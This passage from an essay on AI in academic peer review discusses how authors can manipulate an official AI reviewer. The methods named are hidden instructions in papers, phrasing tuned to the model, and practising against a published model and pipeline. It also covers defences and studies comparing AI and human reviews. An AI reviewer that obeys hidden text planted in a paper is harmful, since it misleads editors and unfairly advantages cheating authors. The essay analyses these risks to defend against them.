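When reviewers choose their own chatbots, an author has to guess which model will read the paper, but an official system removes that uncertainty. If 1% of authors at AAAI-26 had used a trick that worked on the conference's system, it would have affected about 230 papers. If reviewers had used private chatbots instead, the trick would have affected only some of those papers, since many reviewers would have used another model or none.

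Authors can also practise on an official system. Keeping the prompts secret makes this harder, but AAAI sent every author the AI's review, so they could see how it had responded. Biswas and colleagues have also published the model's name and the order of the stages. That is enough information to build an imitation. Some respondents to their survey already worried that authors would write to suit the AI's preferences at the expense of the science.

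*AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) describes a proposal by Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard University that would let authors practise openly on an AI reviewer. Journals would publish an official prompt, and authors would revise their papers until they were satisfied with the AI's review. They would then submit that review with a letter about any remaining disagreements. The editor would also read a second AI review, generated from a prompt the journal kept private.

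The second review, using the private prompt, may expose an author who has only found phrases that the public prompt rewards, since real improvements to the paper should make both reviews better. But phrases that earn a better review under one prompt may well do so under another, so the journal would be safer using a different model for the second review. When Li, Zhang and colleagues tried their reworded abstracts on other models, fewer of the papers benefited.

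With a single system, the organisers can also block a new attack for every paper on the same day, provided someone is looking for attacks and they learn of it. Reviewers with private chatbots would each have to wait for their own provider to block it.

### Do better reviews justify more authority?

The case for relying on AI reviewers became stronger in October 2026. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.8 with human experts on 124 papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before researchers submit them to a journal. The experts had written 134 reviews, and 88% of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated the reviews they received as high or very high quality.

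GPT-5.5, another company's model, compared each pair of reviews of the same paper in both orders, and a review won only if the model judged it better both times. King and Worthington report that the AI review ranked higher in 87% to 100% of pairs, depending on the aspect. Dolan (2026) adds in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that when the model also had the manuscript, it still chose the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs.

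A model may favor text written in the style of other models. To check this, the researchers rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, and the AI reviews still came out ahead. They also asked three former journal editors to judge ten pairs of human and AI reviews without knowing which was which. According to Turner, the editors chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments. Incorrect claims were about a third as frequent in the AI reviews as in the human ones, and the AI reviews cited no invented sources.

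Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, points out that an LLM came up with the criteria for the comparison, most of the papers were quantitative, and the editors may not have been experts in the papers' subjects. These are reasons to doubt the size of the lead, but they hardly explain a result of 26 to 4. Erz himself thinks LLMs are excellent at reviewing papers and uses them on his own drafts.

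AI has a smaller advantage in studies that use other methods. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours assessing 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer of each paper, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) finds that AI reviews cover more of the concerns that people raise than a single human review does, but most of this advantage disappears after adjusting for length. The models and papers differed between the studies, so newer models may explain some of King and Worthington's stronger result.

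Their comparison measured how good the reviews were as advice. The rapidPeer service asks reviewers to help the author and not to focus on whether the paper suits a particular journal. A model can give very good advice and still be poor at deciding which papers to accept, as GPT-5's two-thirds acceptance rate in Verma's study suggests.

The authors also had no reason to cheat. Someone who asks for comments on a draft wants to hear about its faults, so hiding an instruction to praise it would be pointless. Once the same AI review helps to decide whether a journal publishes the paper, the author has a reason to hide one. King and Worthington list manipulation among the known concerns about AI reviewers, but their experiment measured quality on papers that nobody was using to manipulate the review.

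If editors respond to such results by trusting AI reviews more, manipulation becomes more rewarding. In the calculation above, the AI review changed readers' evaluations 14% of the time, and hidden text succeeded through an unscreened official tool 2.5% of the time. If the AI review changed their evaluations 70% of the time, hidden text would succeed 12.6% of the time, even though the model would be no easier to manipulate.

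Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, argue for limiting the power of any single reviewer, human or AI. They reason that nobody can check a judgment about a paper's novelty or importance when the decision is made, so nobody can show that a reviewer, however good, is reliable on those questions. They propose that whoever criticises a paper shouldn't also turn that criticism into a recommendation, and that someone else should check important judgments before they count. They also propose that authors should be able to challenge those judgments and that unsupported reviews should stay on record.

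These limits would also reduce the harm from a manipulated review, though Wang and colleagues designed them for ordinary error. The AAAI pilot already met some of them. Its AI reviews made no recommendation, and authors whose papers reached the second phase could reply to them. But authors have little reason to point out faults that a review missed in their own papers. The independent check therefore matters most against manipulation, and it has to come from someone who has read the paper, because the hidden text can also sway a second model that checks the review against the same file.
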